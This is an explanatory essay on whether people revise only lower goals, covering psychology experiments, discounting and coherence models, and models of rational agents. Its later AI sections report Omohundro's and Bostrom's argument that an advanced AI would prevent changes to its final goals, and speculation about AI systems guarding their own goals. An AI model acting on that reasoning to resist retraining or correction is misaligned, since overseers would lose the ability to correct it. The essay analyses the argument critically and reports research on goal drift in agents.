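All three goals fit the record perfectly, so it gives no reason to prefer any one of them. They would also have fitted if she had done the opposite. If she had stayed in on the rainy evening, a defender could have said that rain is unpleasant, that no one would have seen her run, or that she was tired.

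With two options in each of four decisions, she could have produced 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different records. If a defender can reinterpret a goal after each decision, the goal fits all 16, so its fit is no evidence for it. If he had instead written down beforehand which option each goal favoured, each goal would fit only one record, and a person deciding by tossing coins would match it one time in 16, or about 6%. If he made a different prediction for each of the three goals, one would match by luck 3 times in 16, or about 19%. A match is therefore weaker evidence the more hidden goals a defender tries.

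Evolutionary psychologists face this difficulty when they explain why they write commentaries. Neuberg and Schaller mention writing their commentary as a goal with no obvious connection to reproduction. Dubourg and Chambon say evolved motives to appear competent, to learn, and to repay the public that employs them led them to write theirs. Their explanation may be true, but they could also have explained declining to write it by an evolved motive to save effort.

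Explaining the exceptions by a hidden higher goal is close to the mistake of calling a goal higher just because it prevailed. But the claim that people want only pleasure becomes empty only if its defenders never accept that anything could count against it.

### How to test for a hidden goal

To test the defence, researchers would have to name the deeper goal in advance and say which choices it favours. They could then satisfy that goal in some other way. If the person held her aim only for the sake of the deeper goal, she should lose interest in the aim. She should also drop it if she learns that it can't serve the deeper goal. Nobody ever has all the pleasure they could want, so if the deeper goal is pleasure, researchers would instead test whether she switches when something else offers more of it.

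To show that she wanted a goal only as a means to a higher one, a person must stop caring about it as well as stop pursuing it, because research on goal disengagement shows that people can give up their efforts and still mind the loss. Miriam could have been tested at twenty with an offer of delightful work that was no use to anyone. If she had refused it and been sorry to see useful work go undone, that would have shown that she didn't want to be useful merely for her own pleasure.

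Daniel Batson and colleagues tested a hidden goal in roughly this way in 1981. They wanted to know whether people help someone in pain only to relieve their own distress at watching. Forty-four women students watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had to watch only the first two of ten rounds if they didn't help, and the others had to watch them all. The experimenters also told some students that Elaine shared their values and interests, to make them feel more for her. These are the percentages who offered to take the shocks:

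| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Elaine was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Thought Elaine was like them | 91% | 82% |

The students who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved largely as if their hidden goal was to stop watching her suffer. When leaving was easier, most left. Those who felt close to her helped even when they could leave, so a wish to stop watching doesn't explain their behaviour.

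With only 11 students in each group, these percentages are imprecise. The experiment also ruled out only one hidden goal. The students might still have helped to avoid feeling guilty later, which leaving wouldn't have prevented. Batson spent years testing such alternatives. Defenders of the hierarchical view can always suggest another hidden goal, but each one needs its own test.

### Goals with nothing in charge

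If no hidden goal explains all the exceptions, perhaps people's goals compete with one another and have no higher goal above them. Julie Huang and John Bargh proposed a theory of this kind in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They suggest that an active goal, whether conscious or not, directs a person's attention, judgement and behaviour towards its own completion, even at the expense of her other interests. Her behaviour can look inconsistent because different goals are active at different times.

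The word "selfish" comes from Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene". Genes have no desires, but natural selection spreads those that get copied more, whether or not this is good for the animals that carry them. On Huang and Bargh's theory, Franklin's appetite could change his view of cod without serving a higher goal. Once the smell of frying had made eating his active goal, he would have judged the fish in whatever way helped him eat it.

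The comparison with genes is weak at an important point, because genes that do well leave more copies. *Cui bono?* asks what a goal gains by being completed if it isn't copied, and how it gets a person to act. If goals have to offer her something she wants, they look much like ordinary preferences. *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (Ainslie, 2014) similarly objects that Huang and Bargh think features of a situation activate goals, a process called priming, but don't explain why one feature beats another when the two activate conflicting goals.

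Other critics question how selfish the goals are. Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014), in *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, argue that unconscious goals grow out of people's conscious choices about their own wellbeing, and that a goal disappears when a person achieves it. Carruthers (2014), in *Unconsciously competing goals can collaborate or compromise*, accepts most of the theory but adds that two active goals may each be partly achieved. Nanay, in *Unconscious Goals*, finds the definition of a goal ambiguous, since it could mean the end of the particular action someone is about to perform or something less specific. *The effects of being conscious* (2014) calls for tests on concrete, long-term goals, where the conscious self may have a larger role. Such goals matter most here because Miriam spent years reconsidering hers.

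The evidence on priming is also mixed. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce a well-known finding that words about achievement make people perform better. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found that priming with words affected behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation on average, with a stronger effect for goals people valued more. This suggests that a situation can bring a goal to mind, but whether people act on it depends partly on how much they want it.

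### Bargaining between Tuesdays

In Ainslie's theory, interests compete with one another and nothing is in charge. An interest is a set of behaviours and thoughts that a particular source of reward maintains, so an interest in late dinners lasts as long as the dinners are rewarding.

Interests conflict over time because people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. In a simple version of this hyperbolic curve, a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away has a present value of

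*V* = *A* / (1 + *D*).

Suppose a dinner on Tuesday is worth 5 to the runner at the time, and a run that evening would make her feel fit two days later, which is worth 12. On Sunday, the dinner is worth 5/3 ≈ 1.7 and the run 12/5 = 2.4, so she plans to run. On Tuesday evening, the dinner is worth 5 and the run 12/3 = 4, so she goes to dinner. Neither reward has changed size, and she has learned nothing. If she discounted every day's delay by the same percentage, her preference would never reverse like this.

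She can still end up running if she sees Tuesday's choice as a sign of what she will do on later Tuesdays. If it seems to settle four weeks of choices, she compares four dinners with four runs:

- Four dinners: 5/1 + 5/8 + 5/15 + 5/22 ≈ 6.2
- Four runs: 12/3 + 12/10 + 12/17 + 12/24 ≈ 6.4

The runs now win. Ainslie describes this as mostly intuitive bargaining between interests that expect to dominate at different times. In his 2025 commentary on Murayama and Jach, he suggests that people may form high-level goals in this way, when many distant rewards can outweigh a nearby one only if they are combined. The aim of being fit would then get its strength from the runner's many small choices and would not govern them from above.

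Ainslie's theory also explains what excuses are for. If a person sees an indulgence as breaking a rule, she loses confidence that she will keep the rule in future, and the bargain may collapse. An excuse lets her indulge without thinking she has broken the rule. Once Franklin decided that cod had forfeited their protection, he could eat one without admitting to himself that he couldn't keep a resolution.

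Explaining a choice by competing interests can be as empty as explaining it by a hidden goal if a psychologist identifies the stronger interest only by looking at what the person chose. But the discounting curve makes the testable prediction that people will often reverse a choice when the smaller reward gets close, and in many experiments they do. The curve explains temporary changes of preference better than lasting changes such as Franklin's return to eating meat.

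### Goals chosen by habit

Past reward may explain some longer-lasting changes. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people sometimes select a goal by habit, which is fast but adapts slowly, and then plan how to achieve it, which takes more effort but adapts quickly. Researchers had mostly treated habit and planning as competing processes.

In their experiment, people played a game for points. On each turn they chose between two numbers, one that usually led to a blue screen and one that usually led to a red screen. There were four numbers in all, two for each color, so a player with the same goal on two turns might need a different number each time. The screens paid points, in amounts that drifted over time. Occasionally the game sent players to a green screen instead, which was equally likely whatever they chose.

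Suppose a player picks 1 because she wants blue, lands on green by chance, and wins points there. On the next turn she has to choose between 3, which usually leads to blue, and 4, which usually leads to red. Different ways of learning predict different effects of her win:

| How she learns | What the win changes | Effect on her next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | Her estimate of what green pays | None, since 3 and 4 lead to green equally often |
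| Habits of action | Her tendency to pick 1 | None, since 1 isn't available |
| Habits of goal selection | Her tendency to aim for blue | She is more likely to pick 3 |

Players were more likely to aim for the same colour again after a win on green than after a loss, as predicted in the last row. They could not learn from the win whether blue was more rewarding than red. They still chose the right number to reach the colour, which suggests that they were planning how to reach a goal they had picked out of habit.

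So a goal can grow stronger without serving any higher goal better than before. But the players presumably wanted points throughout, and none of them came to want blue screens for their own sake. The experiment shows a lower goal drifting away from what would best serve a higher one, not an upward revision.

A person's planning may also stop before it reaches any final goal. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports that people playing a three-stage game planned part of the way ahead and relied on habit for the rest. If the runner thinks ahead only as far as being fit, and she has learned from experience to value fitness highly, she may not need a higher goal to keep running.

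Habits of goal selection also make it harder to tell when a means has become an end. When Daniel found a practice room in a new city, he may have wanted to play the cello for its own sake, or he may have selected the goal of playing out of habit and then planned how to reach it. Waiting for the habit to fade might not show which explanation is right, because playing for its own sake is rewarding and could keep the habit going.

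## What models of agents assume about goal revision

In the models of agents that economists and computer scientists use most, an agent's beliefs and plans change but its final standard of success doesn't. The revision claim is true of these agents, as it is of Powers's control loops, because the modeller built them that way.

### Beliefs change and utilities don't

In expected utility theory, an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

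EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world. *P*(*s*) is how probable the agent thinks state *s* is, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state.

Suppose the runner gives a utility of 10 to a run in dry weather, 2 to a run in the rain and 6 to a swim indoors. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, a run has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so she runs. If a new forecast then raises the chance to 80%, the expected utility of a run falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so she swims. Her belief and her plan have changed, but her three utilities are the same.

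Suppose that after a wet winter she comes to love running in the rain and would give it a 9. An economist can describe her with a new utility function, but expected utility theory has no rule for getting from the old function to the new one. The economist could instead keep the function fixed by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "running in the rain and loving it" had a utility of 9 all along. But this assumes that she already had a standard for ranking outcomes that include her own future tastes. That standard would be another hidden higher goal, which she may never have had.

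Expected utility theory doesn't require goals to form a tree. The runner's utilities could reflect several final goals, such as fitness and friendship, with no goal above them. But the theory treats how much each goal counts as fixed, and for Miriam that changed when she came to care more about living near her family than about promotion.

Many planning programs in computer science work the same way. *Evaluative Cognition* describes planners that take as given a function assigning a value to each possible state of the world, then work out a policy, which specifies the best action in each state. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds subgoals, but the basic reward still comes from outside the learner.

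### Why an agent might protect its goals

A fixed utility function could be just a convenient simplification. But Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a short version of the argument:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
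2. It is more likely to act for that goal later if it still has the goal later.
3. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal.

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He calls this goal-content integrity. He applies it only to final goals, and expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. An agent that always followed this reasoning would revise its lower goals for the sake of its higher ones, but would not change its highest goals.

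Bostrom's argument gives an agent a reason to prevent a change to its goals, but the agent can act on that reason only if it sees the change coming and can stop it. If someone had offered Miriam, at twenty, a pill that would make her love teaching and stop caring whether her work was useful, she would have had a reason to refuse it, because it would have made a good career, by her standards at the time, less likely. Instead, ten years in the classroom changed what she wanted. People often can't foresee or prevent such changes, but a computer program that could inspect and edit its own goals might be able to do both.

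Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may change its own final goals on purpose:

- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it has different ones.
- Other agents simply have preferences about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that is motivated by compassion.
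- Part of its utility function is expensive to store and will probably never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

In an invented example of the first of these, an agent wants only to make paperclips. A supplier would provide enough wire for 100 paperclips if the agent later repaired the supplier's roof, which would use up resources worth 40 paperclips. The supplier realizes that the agent would skip the repairs once it had the wire, so it refuses and the agent gets nothing. If the agent could verifiably come to value keeping its agreements for their own sake, it would get the wire, repair the roof and end up 60 paperclips better off. Adding this second goal is therefore the best way for the agent to serve its original one.

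The revision claim is therefore false even of some perfectly rational maximizers. The agent changes its highest goal for the sake of that same goal, which can't be higher than itself. It is less clear whether this counts as an upward revision, because the agent changes its goal to get wire, which it wants only for making paperclips. The change can also outlast its purpose, since the agent will keep its agreements after the wire runs out, even when breaking them would let it make more paperclips.

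Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. He suggests that this may often be because they don't know exactly what their goals are, so they want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. But he accepts that people also willingly change the goals themselves. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Perhaps she already wants to become someone who loves another person in that way, or wants the experience of being a parent, which requires coming to love the child like that.

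These explanations are plausible, but each proposes a further goal and needs its own evidence. They also explain only why she would take on a new end. If she later stops caring about work she once thought essential to her life, she may never have wanted or expected that part of the change.

### Capable minds without a fixed goal

In 2022 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist asked why so many people expected advanced AI to have a fixed final goal. The question was about a design in which an outermost loop pursues one goal and determines when to use the agent's abilities, such as planning or proving theorems. Nothing that happens inside the loop can change the goal, so control runs only from the top down.

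Writers who expect AI to improve very quickly often cite how quickly humans overtook other apes. Nostalgebraist replied that humans don't have a fixed goal. They can be very good at achieving an aim, but their aims change over the years, and they often allow or even welcome the change. A fixed goal also explains little about what an agent can do, since wanting as many paperclips as possible doesn't teach anyone how to make one.

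nostalgebraist gave five examples of people's goals changing. Some people who grew up eating meat give it up after coming to care about animals. Others gain or lose religious faith, and with it the purpose of serving God. Mathematicians devote their lives to a subject they once had never heard of. Parents find a kind of value in their children that they hadn't anticipated. And nostalgebraist's own youthful wish to discover the one true theory of ethics gradually faded.

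Few of these examples are clear upward revisions. A woman who stops trying to serve God because she no longer believes in him has changed her mind about a fact. A mathematician who discovers her subject has gained a new goal, as Kate did with surgery, and may not have changed an old one. A new vegetarian gives up meat for the sake of animals, but she didn't eat meat for their sake before, so neither goal is above the other. Nostalgebraist conceded that a decision theorist could explain each example separately. But together they make it hard to believe that one fixed goal controls a whole human life, because the same goal would have to explain all of them.

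One commenter proposed that keeping the body fed, warm and safe might be a fixed goal above all the others. It is hard to persuade people to stop eating. But others pointed out that some people starve themselves to death or choose martyrdom, and that staying alive doesn't explain why people go on dates or go to college. The body's needs seem to be among people's strongest goals, but not above all the others.

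Rob Bensinger, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that unstable goals tend to become stable. An agent whose goals keep changing may eventually arrive at goals that make it resist further change, and it will then keep them. If it has a 5% chance of reaching such goals each year, the chance that its goals are still drifting after 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

This calculation assumes that the agent's protection never fails. If there is also a 5% chance each year that it fails, in the long run the agent's goals will be protected only about half of the time. People's protection does seem to fail, as when Franklin gave up his resolution after smelling the cod. An AI system that could copy its goals and check them for changes might protect them much more reliably. So people's lives are good evidence that a capable mind doesn't need a fixed top goal, but weak evidence that it would still lack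 one after learning to edit itself.

Another answer to Bensinger is that an agent with shifting or mixed goals has a reason not to settle on one, because a powerful optimizer of a single goal does badly by almost every other standard. The runner, for example, has four spare hours a week, and successive hours of running add 10, 6, 3 and 1 units of health. If she cared only about health and had no better use for the time, she would run for all four hours. If she ran for only two, she would still get 16 of the 20 units and have time for her friends. As long as she cares about friendship, or thinks she might later, she would be foolish to turn herself into someone who cares only about health.

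This is a good reason not to become a single-minded maximizer, but she could avoid becoming one and still have fixed goals. If she settled permanently on a balance between health and friendship, Bostrom's argument would give her the same reason to protect that balance.

### Goals that are hard to replace

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that people's goals divide into final and instrumental ones. On his account, a child starts with a few early values and develops strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. He thinks we could describe the resulting goals completely by saying which have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them final.

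He compares this to evolution. Plants' genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, but only because so many later genes depend on them. They look like the purpose of the whole process because other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Yet natural selection would get rid of them if a better alternative could arise without disrupting everything that depends on them.

One reply to Ngo instead compared a person's goals to the people in an organization. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are several layers of management. The founders can fire staff who stop being useful, but some become hard to fire, and the founders may find that the staff have started to push them around. Some founders retire, and others lose a power struggle. Mill's miser would then be like a firm whose accounts department has taken over. Ngo used the comparison himself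 to argue that a person can't create a subgoal without giving it some influence of its own, just as a company can't hire people without letting them affect its culture.

Other replies raised several objections:

- Many people do a job for years and never come to love it, while others love something the first time they try it. So means don't always harden into ends, and ends don't always begin as means.
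- Someone who eats spinach only for her health would stop if she learned that it did her no good, but someone who likes the taste of chocolate doesn't depend on any such belief. The old distinction explains this difference.
- If an organization's founders could press a button that prevented all such drift at no cost, perhaps they should press it. In that case Ngo has described how people are now, and a more rational agent might still look like Bostrom's.

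The objection about spinach seems right, since whether running is only a means for the runner doesn't depend on how easy it would be to replace. Ngo's account works better as an explanation of stability. A man who works only for his salary may find his job almost impossible to leave because his house, his marriage and his pension depend on it. A song that a woman loves for its own sake may be forgotten by next summer. So Ngo's account predicts, much as Hinkle's does, that a goal will resist change more when more goals are connected to it, regardless of its place in the hierarchy.

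### A model with no goal in charge

In *Deliberative coherence*, Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard (1996) present a model in which a person chooses goals and actions together. They argue that choosing the right plan is often choosing the most coherent one, and describe a computer program, DECO, that does this.

*How to Make Decisions* (Thagard 2001) treats choosing a plan as a problem of satisfying constraints. A person sorts her possible goals and actions into those she accepts and those she rejects. An action and a goal it helps to achieve are linked by a positive constraint, which she satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Incompatible goals or actions are linked by a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Some goals also have priority because they are desirable in themselves. The most coherent plan satisfies the greatest total weight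 of constraints.

This can be worked out by hand for a small case. Suppose the runner took up running in order to be strong and supple. She knows that a gym class would do more for this, but she has time for only one of them. The weights, which are invented, are:

- Being strong and supple has a priority of 2.
- Running helps with this goal a little, with a weight of 1.
- The gym helps with it a lot, with a weight of 4.
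- Running and the gym are incompatible, with a weight of 5.

In the middle column of the next table, she runs only as a means, so running has no priority of its own. In the right-hand column, she has come to love running, which gives it a priority of 3.

| What she accepts | Total if running is only a means | Total if she loves running |
|---|---|---|
| Gym, strong and supple | **11** | 11 |
| Running, strong and supple | 8 | 11 |
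| Running only | 9 | **12** |
| Running, gym, strong and supple | 7 | 10 |

The other four combinations all total 6 or less. If running is only a means, she does best to swap it for the gym, which changes a lower goal for the sake of a higher one. If she loves running, she does best to keep it and drop the goal she took it up for, which is an upward revision. She reaches both results by the same procedure, and no higher goal determines her choice.

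Dropping the goal scores higher because a positive constraint is satisfied when both of its elements are accepted or both are rejected. If she runs and still wants to be strong and supple, she satisfies that goal's priority (2) and its link with running (1). But she violates its link with the gym (4), since she accepts the goal and rejects the best way of achieving it. If she drops the goal, she loses 3 but gains 4, because she then rejects both the goal and the gym.

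This rule needs defending, because people often go on wanting what they can't or won't do anything about. The man who can't get penicillin for his sister still wants her to live. In a coherence model, he keeps this want only if its priority is high enough. The model therefore has a built-in tendency towards sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they can't get. This might make it a good description of how people change, but it would be a poor guide to how they should.

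The example has only eight combinations, but 30 goals and actions would have more than a billion. DECO therefore approximates the answer with a network of simple, neuron-like units. Each goal or action has its own unit. Supporting links connect units that fit together, and inhibiting links connect those that don't. Activity spreads through the network until it settles, and the units that end up active represent the accepted goals and actions.

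In *Inference to the best plan*, Thagard and Millgram (1995) applied the program to Howard, a decision theorist who had a job offer from Harvard. They gave him three basic goals of equal priority: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and being happy himself. His happiness and his family's happiness support each other. This would form a loop in a diagram of means and ends, but the program can handle it because every link in its network runs both ways. The program selected moving. When Thagard and Millgram also made comfort desirable in itself, it selected staying.

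They also describe someone who likes running every day and so decides to train for a marathon, choosing the goal to fit the means. In another of their examples, an academic torn between teaching and research decides to write a book based on one of her courses, so that the two goals support each other.

The model is partly hierarchical. Goals with a priority of their own receive activity directly, while actions usually receive it only through the goals, so such goals tend to influence actions more than actions influence them. But even a basic goal can be outweighed. Thagard gives the example of students who think they most want to have fun over the weekend, then realize that fun matters less than an exam or next term's tuition.

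The model's main weakness is that the modeller supplies the weights. Howard's case shows how much depends on them, and a modeller could find weights to fit almost any decision after the fact. DECO also doesn't explain where new goals come from. It shows precisely how an agent could revise its goals without a top goal, but to show that people do it this way, researchers would have to measure the weights first and then predict the revision.

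### Working out what somebody wants

The choice of model matters in practice when software tries to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Suppose a fitness app suggests a session each week and records whether the runner lifts weights or runs. In the first 40 weeks, she lifts weights 36 times and runs four times. In the next ten, she runs nine times.

If the app's designers assumed that her aims were fixed, the app will pool all 50 weeks, estimate a 26% chance that she will run next week, and treat most of her recent runs as noise. If they also assumed a goal hierarchy in which her weekly sessions serve strength, the app may classify the runs as a new way of building strength and suggest hill sprints, which would build more. But she no longer cares much about strength and wants to run along the river.

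An app that looked only at the last ten weeks would predict her next session better, but it might still misunderstand why she changed her routine. Her gym may have closed for repairs, or she may be giving in to a preference for fresh air that she later regrets. An assistant that learned from Franklin's dinner on the ship would have served him fish from then on. It would have correctly predicted what he would eat, but it could not have known whether he had changed his principle or broken it.

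Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want or ought to want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a broader criticism, arguing that people construct their preferences from values that may not be comparable on a single scale, so a utility function can leave out much of what people care about. They proposed that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on.

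In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people's preferences are layered, change over time and form partly through interaction, including interaction with the software designed to learn them. A system that matches what someone wants at one moment may therefore misrepresent her longer-term commitments. They model a person's preferences as part of the changing state of the world, and an AI system's actions can alter those preferences.

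Once preferences can change, a designer has to decide which version of the person the system should serve. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Systems that learn by imitating people favour their earlier preferences, systems trained on people's ratings favour later ones, and recommendation systems tend to favour whatever engages people at the moment. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which a system may do only what is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. This rule may leave the system with little to do. For example, it might not be allowed to suggest a promotion that would take Miriam away from home, because of her preferences at thirty-five, and it could not suggest that she stay in the same classroom until fifty, because of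 her preferences at twenty.

Kanwal and Tran propose that people should be able to endorse, at the end, how the system has influenced them. This test has the same problem as regret, because Mill's miser would endorse the influences that made him a miser. Partly for this reason, they add other constraints, including limits on manipulation.

Their proposal also includes something like the revision claim. They describe a person who works for money to support her family, but whose job starts to damage her family life. To restore coherence, they say, she may have to revise the instrumental goal so that it supports her commitment to her family again. That is sensible in her case, but a system that always resolved conflicts in this direction would have had Miriam find more useful work and Huck turn Jim in.

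Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose that workplace software should keep an explicit, editable record of what people are trying to achieve. They call human goals "inherently hierarchical", but write of their own diagram that "The graph need not be a tree", because one activity may serve several larger goals. These statements are compatible if "hierarchical" means only that some goals serve others. As evidence of hierarchy, they cite the models of Powers and of Carver and Scheier, which have levels by design, as well as research on how people describe actions more or less abstractly. None of this shows that people revise only their lower goals.

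Molinaro and colleagues also point out that a person's documents and messages record what she has done, so a system could explain her past perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants to do next. They therefore suggest that software should show her its guesses so that she can correct them, and should keep a history of changes showing which goals she stated herself. This history would help researchers study goal revision, because it would preserve what she counted as success before anything changed. Keeping such a record at work would also make it easier for employers to monitor people, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge.

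### Goal drift in AI agents

*Evaluating goal drift in language model agents* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, tested how well AI agents keep to a goal. The researchers gave agents built on language models an explicit goal in their initial instructions, put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals, and measured how far their behaviour departed from the original one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with the models' growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the text got longer.

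These figures are dated, because the model that did best came out in 2024. Molinaro and colleagues cite Arike's experiment and newer studies in which agents departed from their original objective over a long exchange. They conclude only that recording a goal accurately doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it.

The experiment does not show whether an agent that stops acting on its instructions has lapsed, like someone who stops going to the gym in February, or is now pursuing something else. Studies of people often have the same gap. To distinguish the two, researchers could remove the competing pressure and see whether the agent returns to its original goal without a reminder.

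Even a clear result would show very little about human motivation. The experimenters assigned the agents' goals, and nothing in the experiment shows that an agent wanted its goal for its own sake, so there may have been no final goal to revise. The drift also seems to have had a different cause from Miriam's change. She stopped requiring her work to be useful because she had spent ten years finding out what she enjoyed, not because her memory was filling up with examples of useless work.

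The drift also does not refute Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which concerns agents that have final goals, understand what would happen if those goals changed, and can act to prevent the change. An agent that drifts because it copies the pattern of its recent actions may meet none of these conditions.
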